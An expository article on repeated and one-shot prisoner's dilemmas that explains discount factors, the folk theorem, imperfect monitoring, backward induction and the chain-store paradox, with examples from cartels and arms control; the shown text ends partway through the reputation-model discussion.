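# Repeated and one-shot prisoner's dilemmas: how expected future dealings change cooperation among firms and governments

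## The prisoner's dilemma played once and played repeatedly

The prisoner's dilemma is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In it, two parties would both be better off if both showed restraint than if neither did, but each does better by abandoning restraint, whatever the other does. Economists apply the model to firms that could keep their prices high, and political scientists apply it to governments that could limit their arsenals. If the parties meet only once, the model predicts that both will abandon restraint. Much of the research on the game is about how much that changes when they expect to meet again.

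Econlib's *Prisoners' Dilemma* gives a simple example with made-up profits for Coca-Cola and Pepsi. If both charge a high price, each earns $10 million a month. If only one cuts its price, its profit rises to $12 million and its rival's falls to $7 million. If both cut, each earns $9 million. Coca-Cola earns more by cutting whether Pepsi holds its price ($12 million against $10 million) or cuts ($9 million against $7 million). The same is true for Pepsi, so both firms cut and each earns $9 million instead of the $10 million they would have earned by both keeping their prices high.

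Suppose two rival governments are each deciding whether to build a new kind of missile. If neither builds, both save the money and neither is less safe. If only one builds, it gains an edge. If both build, the military balance is unchanged and both have spent the money. If each government would rather spend the money than give up an edge or let its rival gain one, each will build whatever the other does. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, counts arms races among the problems the model fits. He also applies it to tariffs, where each of two industrial countries is better off keeping its trade barriers whatever the other does.

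A government that would rather see neither side armed than be the only one armed is playing a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, the obstacle to cooperation is doubt that the other side will stay unarmed, not the temptation to arm alone.

### The payoff table

Game theorists call restraint "cooperating" and its abandonment "defecting", and they label the four possible payoffs with letters. T is the temptation payoff, for defecting on a cooperator. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. Axelrod's numbers are the usual ones, and they give the payoffs to the player choosing the row:

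| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is therefore better whatever the other player does, so game theorists say it dominates cooperation. To choose it, neither player needs to guess what the other will do or know the other's payoffs.

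Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. If one player switches to cooperation, that player's payoff drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium, because either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

A payoff table is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S and R is larger than the average of T and S. Without the second condition, players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. With Axelrod's numbers, taking turns brings an average of 2.5 a round, compared with 3 from steady cooperation.

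The two players' payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma need not be equal or even in the same units, so a large firm can be in one with a small firm. Cooperation between the players can also harm others. Two firms that keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense, and Axelrod points out that the theory can then be used to work out how to prevent cooperation.

In Axelrod's version of the game, the players have no way to enforce an agreement to cooperate. They cannot bind themselves, leave the game, or change each other's payoffs. They may talk, but promising to cooperate does not change anyone's payoffs.

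### One scale for every table

Experimenters use all sorts of money amounts, which makes their games hard to compare. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory studies, put them on a common scale by subtracting P from every payoff and dividing by R − P. Mutual defection then pays 0, mutual cooperation pays 1, and only two numbers remain:

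| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −ℓ |
| **Defect** | 1 + g | 0 |

The temptation gain, g = (T − R)/(R − P), is the extra a player gets by defecting on a cooperator. The sucker's loss, ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P), is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Both are measured relative to the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, g is 2/2 = 1 and ℓ is 1/2 = 0.5, so defecting on a cooperator adds as much in that round as mutual cooperation adds over mutual defection. The soft-drink figures give g = 2 and ℓ = 2, so the temptation and the loss are both larger relative to the gain from cooperation, although 12 against 10 looks like a milder temptation than 5 against 3.

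A player who is certain that the other will cooperate needs to consider only g, but one who is uncertain must also consider ℓ.

The rescaling assumes that people respond to the relative sizes of the payoffs, not their absolute size. Dal Bó and Fréchette tested this with data from 15 papers and about 157,000 choices. Once they accounted for g, ℓ and the chance of another round, the original scale of the payments had no statistically significant effect on how often people cooperated in these games.

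### From one round to many

The first experiment on the prisoner's dilemma used repeated play. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, an American military research institute, persuaded two colleagues to play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, later made up the story about prisoners for Stanford psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. Many accounts also credit Tucker with the name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), the name first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

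Flood and Dresher's two players did not defect throughout, and the experimenters took this as evidence against Nash's equilibrium. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, objected that a hundred rounds between the same two people are one long game, and that their behaviour in it is no evidence about what would be rational in a game played once. He also distinguished a game with a fixed number of rounds from one that might always continue, and noted that in the open-ended game a fixed chance of stopping has the same effect as a rate of interest on the payoffs.

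Repetition matters because each player can respond to what the other did before. A strategy becomes a rule that covers every possible history, and the number of such rules grows fast with the number of rounds. Rasmusen (2006) notes in *Reputation and Repeated Games* that each player has over two billion strategies in a prisoner's dilemma of only five rounds. A player who defects in one round may meet defection in the next, so expected later rounds can influence present choices. Axelrod wrote that the future can "cast a shadow back upon the present", and researchers have since called this influence the shadow of the future.

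### The discount factor

How long that shadow is depends on how much the next round counts compared with this one. Axelrod gives two reasons why it counts for less. People put a lower value on payoffs that come later, and there is always some chance that the players will not meet again, because one of them goes bankrupt, moves away or dies. The discount factor, written δ, combines them:

δ = patience × continuation probability

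Patience here means the value today of a payoff of 1 that is certain to arrive next round. The continuation probability, p, is the chance of a next round. Suppose a firm values next year's profit at 95 percent of this year's and sees a 90 percent chance that it and its rival will still be competing next year. Multiplying the two gives δ = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

A payoff of 1 in every round has a total value of V = 1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + …. After the first round, the player faces the same series again, discounted by δ, so V = 1 + δV, which gives V = 1/(1 − δ). The firm above values a payoff of 1 every year at about 6.9. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every round from mutual cooperation is worth 30.

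The same sum gives the expected length of the game. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − p). A continuation probability of 0.5 gives two expected rounds, 0.75 gives four, 0.9 gives ten and 0.99 gives a hundred. The firm with δ = 0.855 expects ten rounds with its rival, but because it is impatient, it values them as if there were about seven.

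For a player considering defection, the length of a round is the time the other side needs to detect it and respond, which need not match any calendar period. Axelrod makes this point about arms control in a short adaptation of his book: the quicker one side detects a violation, the sooner the next move comes and the longer the shadow of the future. Suppose a player values a payoff one year away at 0.9 of its present worth. The discount factor per round is about 0.99 if the rival can respond within a month, but about 0.59 if a secret weapons programme stays hidden for five years, even though the player is equally patient in both cases.

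### What people mean by a short horizon

People who complain that a manager or minister has a short horizon may mean any of three things, which the theory treats differently.

A player may be impatient, giving later payoffs little weight even though the relationship will continue. A firm might do this because it is short of cash and borrows at a high rate. Rasmusen gives the extreme case of a thousand percent interest rate, which makes next year practically irrelevant and the game almost the same as one played once.

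A firm's δ may also be low because the relationship will probably end soon, though nobody knows when. A new competitor may enter the market, or one of the two firms may fail. This lowers δ exactly as impatience does, but it affects both firms. One firm's impatience lowers only its own δ, whereas its likely bankruptcy lowers δ for both because the game would end for both.

Or they may mean that the game ends on a known date, as when both sides know a contract runs out on 31 December. Such a date gives the game a last round but is not part of δ. In the last round the players have no future dealings to protect, so game theorists conclude that they will defect in it and, reasoning backwards, in every earlier round too.

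The difference is easy to miss because at the start all three can look alike. The table shows what the remaining rounds are worth, at a payoff of 1 each, in three games:

| | At the start | After 5 rounds | After 9 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience 0.9, no chance of ending | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Full patience, continuation probability 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Full patience, exactly ten rounds | 10 | 5 | 1 |

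In the top two rows, future rounds are worth as much after nine rounds as they were at the start, so a threat to withdraw cooperation remains just as strong. In the bottom row, their value falls as the last round approaches, and the threat weakens. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* gives the example of two construction firms that bid for city contracts. They are in the middle row if the city may stop building after any contract, and in the bottom row if it has announced a programme of ten.

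Rasmusen adds the case in which both players know that the game will stop at some uncertain moment before a fixed date. The longest time it can still run shrinks towards zero, so the theory treats it as a game with a last round. The theory's prediction therefore depends on whether there is a date by which the game must have ended, not only on whether the end is uncertain.

### Equilibrium and credible threats

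Repetition helps only if the players expect defection to have consequences, which means that someone has to be willing to impose them. Nash's definition of equilibrium is too weak to ensure this. It requires that neither player would gain by changing strategy, given the other's strategy, but not that a threat nobody ever tests would be worth carrying out.

Rasmusen gives the example of a chain store that wants to keep competitors out of its markets. Suppose the store threatens a price war against anyone who enters, and every competitor stays away. Neither side gains by changing its plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But once a competitor has entered, the store earns more by sharing the market than by fighting. A competitor who sees this will enter despite the threat.

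In 1975 the German economist Reinhard Selten addressed the problem with a stricter definition of equilibrium. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player gains by departing from the plan after any history, including histories that the plan would never produce. Every threat in such an equilibrium is credible, because carrying it out is in the interest of the player who made it.

Grim trigger is the strategy of cooperating until the other side defects once and defecting forever after. The threat is credible even though carrying it out hurts both players, who then get 1 a round instead of 3. If the other side is going to defect from then on, a player who goes back to cooperating gets 0 instead of 1 and doesn't change what the other side does, so each does best to keep defecting.

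Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. It won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, but its threat to retaliate is often not credible. If one player defects once and then goes back to copying, and the other retaliates, the two take turns defecting. The retaliator gets 5, then 0, then 5, for an average of 2.5, but would get 3 every round by ignoring the defection. Rasmusen makes this point for players who do not discount the future at all. The incentive to retaliate weakens as players value the future more, and with Axelrod's payoffs, ignoring the defection gives the higher payoff for any δ above two thirds.

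## Why an open-ended game can sustain cooperation: the folk theorem

Grim trigger is a credible threat, but it deters defection only if the cooperation a player would lose later is worth more than the gain from defecting now. Whether it is depends on the temptation gain and the discount factor.

### The condition for grim trigger

On the rescaled payoffs, mutual cooperation pays 1 a round and mutual defection pays 0. Suppose the game has no known last round and the other player uses grim trigger. A player who cooperates throughout gets 1 in every round, which is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets 1 + g in that round. From then on the other player always defects, the best reply is to defect too, and every later round pays 0. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if

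1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 1 ≥ (1 + g)(1 − δ), which rearranges to

δ ≥ g/(1 + g)

The value on the right is the critical discount factor, the lowest δ at which mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. The player can't do better by defecting later, because the rest of an open-ended game is worth as much in round ten as in round one.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, g is 1 and the critical value is 0.5. At that δ, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6. Defecting is also worth 6, because it brings 5 at once and then 1 a round, and those later rounds are together worth 1. For fully patient players, δ = 0.5 means a continuation probability of one half, or two expected rounds. For players who are certain to meet again, it means an interest rate of 100 percent a round, which Rasmusen also gets from a table with the same g. This threshold is low. Coca-Cola and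 Pepsi, with g = 2, need a δ of two thirds, or three expected rounds.

The sucker's loss ℓ does not appear in the condition, because the other player is certain to use grim trigger.

No harsher threat could sustain steady cooperation at a lower δ, because any player can guarantee the mutual-defection payoff by defecting in every round, and grim trigger already holds a defector to that payoff. Players may still be able to manage something short of steady cooperation at a lower δ. In the standing example, they can take turns exploiting each other once δ reaches 0.25, because each will then accept 0 in one round to get 5 in the next. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives an example of a dilemma in which no such intermediate arrangement is possible. Constant defection is the only equilibrium for any δ below one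 half, and many others appear at one half.

### The theorem

Steady cooperation is one of many outcomes that patient players can sustain. Game theorists knew this by the 1950s, but nobody published it at the time, so they call the general result the folk theorem.

A pair of average payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by mixing the outcomes in the table. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the feasible pairs are the four outcomes (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1) and all weighted averages of them. For example, (2, 2) is feasible because the players can both cooperate in half the rounds and both defect in the other half.

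A pair of payoffs is individually rational if each player gets more than their minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other player can force on them when they respond as well as possible. In the running example the minimax payoff is 1, because the worst the other side can do is defect in every round, and a player who defects in return gets 1.

For two players, the theorem is that for any feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every δ above it, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the players' average payoffs are that pair. (The average is the discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ, so a payoff of 3 in every round gives an average of 3.) The proof lets the players condition their moves on a public random event, such as a coin toss that both can see. Without such an event, they can still come as close to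 the pair as they like.

Many of these equilibria are unfair. Suppose both players cooperate in every odd round, and in every even round the first defects while the second cooperates. The first averages about 4 per round and the second about 1.5. If δ is about 0.85 or higher, the second player still does better by accepting this than by setting off permanent defection, which gives only 1 per round. An arrangement in which the second player always cooperates and the first never does can't be an equilibrium, because the second would get 0 per round and could get at least 1 by defecting.

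### Three versions

The folk theorem of the 1950s was about Nash equilibrium. The players follow an agreed path, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff forever. If everyone is patient enough, nobody gains by departing. But the punishment may also hurt the punishers, who may do better by not carrying it out, so the threat can be empty, like the chain store's.

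Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a punishment that nobody has a reason to abandon. Once any player deviates, everyone plays the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game from then on. Grim trigger is this strategy applied to the prisoner's dilemma. Friedman was concerned only with Nash equilibrium, as Fudenberg and Maskin point out, but his strategies also meet Selten's stricter standard. His result covers only payoffs that every player prefers to those of the one-shot equilibrium.

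In 1986 Fudenberg and Maskin removed that limitation for games with two players, and for larger games under an extra condition. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, had already done so for players who don't discount the future. Their method was to punish a defector for just long enough to cancel the gain, then punish anyone who failed to carry out that punishment, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that this can fail if players discount the future even slightly. When punishing hurts the punisher more than the victim, each further punishment must be longer than the last, but distant rounds count for so little that extra length eventually stops making a punishment worse. They instead used a single punishment phase of fixed length, which restarts if either player departs from it.

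In the prisoner's dilemma, Friedman's theorem and Fudenberg and Maskin's cover the same payoffs, because the one-shot equilibrium already gives each player the minimax payoff. They cover different payoffs when two firms choose how much to produce. In the one-shot equilibrium, called the Cournot outcome, both firms make a profit, but either could hold the other's profit to zero by flooding the market. Therefore, only Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem can cover an arrangement in which a dominant firm leaves its rival with less than the Cournot profit.

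### What the theorem does not settle

Constant defection remains an equilibrium at every δ. If the other player will defect whatever happens, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff without changing what the other does later. Patient players therefore have at least two equilibria, and usually a very large number, and the theorem does not predict which one they will play.

Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, extended the point from players' payoffs to their actions. He proved that any sequence of actions over any finite stretch of time can be part of some subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. Ten years of high prices and ten years of price war are therefore both consistent with the theory. He concluded that an economist who explains an industry's behaviour by one of these equilibria must also justify choosing it over the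 others.

The economist Jean Tirole called this multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches". Dal Bó and Fréchette dispute the usual solution, which is to assume that players will find the equilibrium that is best for them. Many players in laboratory experiments don't. The theory's firm conclusion is that players who care only about the payoffs in the table can't sustain steady cooperation when they have too little at stake in future rounds. When they have enough at stake, cooperation is possible, but whether it happens depends on what each player expects of the other.

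### Doubt about the other player

Suppose δ is 0.75 in the standing example, and each player chooses once and for all between grim trigger and constant defection. On the rescaled payoffs, two players who both choose grim trigger get 4 each in total. A constant defector who meets grim trigger gets 2, two constant defectors get 0 each, and a grim-trigger player who meets a constant defector gets −0.5. Each player does best by matching the other's choice, so the game is a stag hunt, and the only remaining reason to defect is doubt that the other player will choose grim trigger.

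Game theorists have a standard test for such doubt, which they call risk dominance and which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed. A strategy passes if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other equally likely to use either one. Grim trigger brings 1/(1 − δ) against grim trigger and −ℓ against constant defection. Constant defection brings 1 + g and 0. With even odds, grim trigger is at least as good if

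½ × 1/(1 − δ) − ½ × ℓ ≥ ½ × (1 + g)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ)

In the standing example this threshold is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a player with no doubts. For the soft-drink firms it rises from 0.67 to 0.8. In a table that experimenters have used, with g = 1 and ℓ = 8, it rises from 0.5 under the first condition to 0.9 under the stricter one.

The same comparison works for any odds. A player should choose grim trigger if the probability that the other has chosen it is at least

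(1 − δ)ℓ / (1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ))

In the standing example, that probability falls quickly as δ rises:

| δ | Confidence in the other player needed to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

A longer shadow of the future thus both makes cooperation possible and reduces the loss from a failed attempt at it relative to the gain from a successful one. If ℓ is 8 and δ is 0.75, a player needs to be 80 percent sure that the other will cooperate, even though mutual cooperation is comfortably an equilibrium.

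Spagnolo and Blonski, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, argue that economists who model cartels and long-term business relationships are wrong to leave out ℓ. They find that every cooperative equilibrium fails the risk-dominance test over a large range of payoffs and discount factors, and that cooperation is then often implausible even though it is an equilibrium. Their case is good, but the threshold of (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ) assumes by convention that players have only two strategies and that each player thinks the other is equally likely to choose either, when they may know a good deal about each other. Talking beforehand could also change what players expect, and Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives a different critical discount factor for players who can do so. The laboratory evidence supports the stricter threshold as a guide to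 where cooperation becomes common, though meeting it does not guarantee cooperation.

### Defections that stay hidden

Both conditions assume that the other side learns of a defection by the end of the round. *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, lists fast enough observation of the others' behaviour and a high enough discount factor among the key ingredients of any such result.

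Suppose a defection stays hidden for k rounds. The defector gets 1 + g in each of them, while the other side goes on cooperating, and 0 in every round after that. The hidden rounds are worth (1 + g)(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ), as before, so it is at least as good if 1 ≥ (1 + g)(1 − δᵏ), or

δᵏ ≥ g/(1 + g)

With k = 1 this is the original condition. With δ = 0.9 and g = 1, the lag can be at most six rounds, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. The longest lag that cooperation can survive varies a good deal with both numbers:

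| | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | 10 rounds | 21 rounds | 109 rounds |
| g = 1 | 6 rounds | 13 rounds | 68 rounds |
| g = 2 | 3 rounds | 7 rounds | 40 rounds |

If the weapons programme stays hidden for five years and δ is 0.9 a year, δᵏ is 0.59, which is enough for restraint if g is 1 but not if g is 2. Inspections that cut the lag to two years would raise δᵏ to 0.81, which is enough in both cases.

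### Shorter punishments

Permanent defection is the strongest deterrent, but it is also the most expensive if something goes wrong. Players can often manage with less. If they respond to a defection by defecting for n rounds and then going back to cooperation, the defector gains g at once and loses 1 in each of the n rounds, so the punishment deters if

δ + δ² + … + δⁿ ≥ g

With g = 1, one round is never enough, because a loss of 1 next round is worth less than a gain of 1 now. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.62. The table compares several responses in the standing example:

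| Response to a defection | Lowest δ at which it deters |
|---|---|
| Defect forever (grim trigger) | 0.50 |
| Both defect for three rounds, then cooperate | 0.54 |
| Both defect for two rounds, then cooperate | 0.62 |
| Tit for tat | 0.67 |
| Defector cooperates for one round while the other defects | 0.67 |

The figure for tit for tat comes from comparing steady cooperation, worth 3/(1 − δ), with defecting every other round, which yields 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on and is worth 5/(1 − δ²). The two are equal at δ = 2/3. Above that value the threat to retaliate is no longer credible, so tit for tat both deters defection and has a credible threat only when δ is exactly 2/3.

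Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, raise a different objection to grim trigger and every other punishment that hurts both sides. Under grim trigger, a defection leaves both players earning 1 in every later round when they could each earn 3, so both would gain by agreeing to cooperate again. If they can talk, they probably will, and a player who foresees this has little to fear from defecting. Farrell and Maskin show that in many games the prospect of renegotiation narrows the range of cooperation that players can sustain.

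The strategy in the last row of the table is one way around the problem. After a defection, the defector has to cooperate for one round while the other player defects, and then both resume cooperation. The injured player gets 5 in that round and so has no reason to call off the punishment. If δ is above one third, the defector does better to accept a 0 than to refuse and delay the return to cooperation. However, deterring defection now requires a δ of 0.67 instead of 0.5.

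### When the evidence is noisy

So far each player has seen exactly what the other did, even if late. In practice, players often see only a result that could have more than one cause. A firm's sales may fall because a rival is secretly cutting prices or because customers are buying less.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, built the standard model of this problem. Several firms sell an identical product and secretly choose how much to make. They all see the market price, which falls if any firm overproduces or if demand is weak, but they can't observe demand directly. The firms agree to restrict output and set a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, every firm produces its Cournot output for a fixed number of periods, then returns to restricted output.

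Each firm weighs the extra profit from producing slightly more against the greater risk of setting off one of these episodes. The trigger price and the length of the episode must make the two balance at the agreed output. With grim trigger and perfect observation, the punishment never happens if the threat works. In this model it happens repeatedly, because weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger even when no firm has cheated.

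No firm in the model ever cheats, and every firm can work out that a low price came from weak demand, but they start a price war anyway. During the price war, each firm's Cournot output is the best reply to the others' output, so no firm gains by cutting its output alone. If the firms ignored low prices whenever they were sure that no one had cheated, each could overproduce without risking a price war, and they would all start doing it.

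In Green and Porter's numerical example, if the price has a 2.5 percent chance of dropping below the trigger in any normal week and each price war lasts ten weeks, the industry has about one price war a year. A cartel that responded to the same signal with grim trigger would last 40 weeks on average and then never recover. Even with short price wars, the firms earn less than a monopolist would. Their best plan is to restrict output somewhat less than a monopolist, which weakens the temptation to cheat and makes price wars rarer or shorter.

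In the model, a price war may be part of how collusion works, though it is usually read as a sign that collusion has collapsed. A regulator who sees prices crash and recover in such an industry therefore can't conclude that competition is taking care of itself. But the result depends on fairly narrow conditions. The industry must be stable, and firms must choose only their output, so that they can't single out a suspected cheat. They must also all see the same imperfect signal. This last condition fails when a city opens sealed bids and publishes the winner, because a cartel of builders can see at once which member cheated.

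Later work has refined the punishments. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, proved that among equilibria in which all firms behave alike, some of the best use only two levels of output. In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), players with noisy observations run a statistical test on the record of play before they punish. Noise also disrupts tit for tat, because one mistaken move sets off alternating retaliation. Strategies related to tit for tat are not equilibrium strategies in a noisy game, yet Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022), in *It's Payback Time*, report that participants in an earlier noisy experiment largely used them.

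### More than two players

If several firms sell the same product at an agreed high price, each gets a share of the profit. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes all of the profit for one round, and the price war that follows leaves every firm with none. With two equal firms, g is 1, as in the standing example. With n equal firms, a firm that undercuts gets the whole profit for that round instead of 1/n of it, so g is n − 1 and the critical discount factor is 1 − 1/n. That is 0.67 for three firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. With more firms, undercutting must also be detected sooner. At δ = 0.9, two firms can tolerate a detection lag of six rounds and five firms a lag of two, while ten firms must detect undercutting by the end of the round in which it happens.

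A larger group doesn't always raise g. Suppose each member can pay 1 to give everybody, itself included, a benefit of 0.5. With three members, g is 1 and the critical value is 0.5. With five, full cooperation is worth three times as much to each member, so g falls to a third and the critical value to 0.25. g depends on how a member's gain from defecting alone compares with its gain from everyone cooperating. In a price cartel, each new member reduces every firm's share of the gain from cooperating, so g rises.

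Players have more reason to doubt that everyone else will cooperate as the group grows. Under grim trigger, one player's defection ends cooperation for all. If each of ten players independently has a 90 percent chance of cooperating, a given player faces only a 39 percent chance that the other nine all will.

Punishment is also harder to target in a large group than between two players, because a general price war hurts those who cooperated along with the one who defected. Fudenberg and Maskin found that the folk theorem can fail with three or more players. In their example, each of three players picks one of two options, and all three get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Any two players could hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but they would also get 0, and no later reward could make up for it without rewarding the third player equally. They prove that every subgame-perfect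 equilibrium gives each player an average of at least one quarter. The theorem holds again if players' payoffs can vary separately, so that the group can reward those who punish without rewarding the offender.

In a large group, some members may also never deal with one another or learn what the others have done. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, surveys models in which the scope for cooperation depends on who meets whom, what they know and what rewards and punishments they can use. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) examines which networks of players allow a folk theorem. For some networks, then, the theorem may not hold at any discount factor below 1.

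## Why a known last round undoes cooperation, and when it does not

The folk theorem covers games with no last round. Suppose instead that two players with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 will meet exactly ten times, and both know it.

Neither player's choice in round ten can affect a later round, so both defect, as they would in a one-shot game. In round nine, a player might cooperate to earn a reward or avoid punishment in round ten. But both will defect in round ten whatever happens, so both defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. Each player ends up with 10 instead of the 30 that steady cooperation would have brought. Game theorists call this way of solving a game, from the last round to the first, backward induction.

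The backward induction argument doesn't use the discount factor, so it holds however patient the players are. The same steps work for a thousand rounds, so making the game longer doesn't sustain cooperation either.

Rasmusen shows that constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome even under Nash's weaker definition, which allows empty threats, so the lack of credible threats near the end is not the only problem. Unlike in the one-shot game, though, always defecting is not a dominant strategy. Over ten rounds against tit for tat, a player who cooperates until the last round and then defects gets 32, while a player who defects throughout gets 14. Defecting from the start therefore makes sense only for a player who expects the other to do much the same.

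### What the argument assumes

Backward induction assumes that both players know when the game ends, know each other's payoffs and know that both are rational. These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that each player knows that the other knows them, and so on without limit.

In a ten-round game, each step back from the last round requires one more layer of knowledge about the players' rationality. To defect in round ten, a player only has to be rational. To rule out cooperating in round nine, a player must also know that the other is rational, because otherwise cooperating in round nine might lead the other to cooperate in round ten. To rule it out in round eight, a player must also know that the other knows both are rational. Round one requires nine layers of knowledge, and in a hundred-round game it would require ninety-nine.

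The players must also keep these beliefs whatever happens. Suppose one of them cooperates in round one, which a rational player is not supposed to do. The other could treat this as a slip and defect as planned, or decide that they had misjudged their opponent. Backward induction requires the first reaction, though the second seems at least as reasonable.

Luce and Raiffa set out the backward induction argument in their 1957 book but did not accept it as advice on how to play. They wrote that they would not defect in every round themselves, and they expected most pairs of players to come to collude tacitly.

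### The chain-store paradox

In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) found the same conflict in a different game. A chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in each town in turn, one competitor decides whether to open a shop. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the store gets 5. If it enters, the store can share the market, which gives both 2, or fight, which gives both 0.

In the twentieth and last town, the store has no later competitors to scare off, so it will share the market and the competitor will enter. Fighting in the nineteenth town is then pointless, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town back to the first. The store therefore earns 40, when it could have earned 100 by keeping everyone out. Yet fighting the first few entrants seems likely to leave the store better off, because each fight costs it 2 and scaring off even one later competitor gains it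 3.

Selten found no mistake in the backward induction, but he called the disagreement between the theory and plausible behaviour disturbing. He linked it to the prisoner's dilemma with a known end and concluded that a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain what people do.

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that players should assign probabilities to every later move and choose the best response to those, rather than reason backward from the last round. Suppose a chain store thinks that fighting one competitor makes each later one somewhat less likely to enter. With nineteen towns to go, a fight is worthwhile if it lowers each competitor's chance of entering by more than about 3.5 percentage points. With one town to go, the reduction would have to be 67 points. The store would then fight early on and give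 up near the end, roughly as one would expect of a real store. The weakness of this approach is that it gives no way to determine the probabilities.

### Two ways for the last round to go

The backward induction argument assumes that the last round has only one equilibrium. This is true of the prisoner's dilemma, but many other games have more than one equilibrium when played once.

Suppose two firms have a third option, a ruinous price war, in addition to cooperating and defecting. The table gives the row player's payoff first:

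| | Cooperate | Defect | Price war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −3, −2 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −3, −2 |
| **Price war** | −2, −3 | −2, −3 | −2, −2 |

This game has two equilibria when it is played once. Both firms can defect, or both can wage a price war, and in either case neither gains by switching alone. In the price war, a firm that stops fighting while the other continues gets −3 instead of −2.

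Now the firms play twice. They plan to cooperate in round one and defect in round two, but if either defects in round one, both start a price war in round two. A firm that follows the plan gets 3 + 1 = 4, while a firm that defects in round one gets 5 − 2 = 3. Without discounting, cooperation in round one is therefore an equilibrium. The threat is credible because mutual defection and a price war are both equilibria of the final round. With discounting, the gain of 2 now must be no larger than the discounted loss of 3 next round, so δ must be at least two thirds.

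The firms still defect in the last round, but this lowers their average payoff less as the game gets longer. They can cooperate in nine of ten rounds and average 2.8, or in 99 of a hundred and average 2.98. More generally, Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that if each player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the one-shot game, the players can come as close as they like to any feasible and individually rational payoffs, provided the game is long enough.

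As with grim trigger, though, firms that can talk may agree to skip the punishment.

### An opponent who might reciprocate

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues kept the ordinary dilemma but relaxed the assumption about rationality. In their model, the column player thinks there is a small probability q that the row player can only play tit for tat. Otherwise, the row player is an ordinary player.

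A tit-for-tat player would never defect on a Column who has been cooperating, so if Row does, it becomes common knowledge that Row is ordinary, and both defect until the end. While many rounds remain, Row would lose much more from this than it would gain from one defection, so an ordinary Row imitates tit for tat. Column then sees only cooperation and learns nothing about which kind of player Row is.

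Column has good reason to cooperate as well. Suppose 100 rounds remain and q is 10 percent. Column can cooperate until Row first defects, and defect from then on. On the rescaled payoffs, with g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, Column then earns 100 if Row plays tit for tat and at worst −0.5 if Row is ordinary, which averages at least 9.5. If Column instead defects in every round, and an ordinary Row does too, Column averages 0.2.

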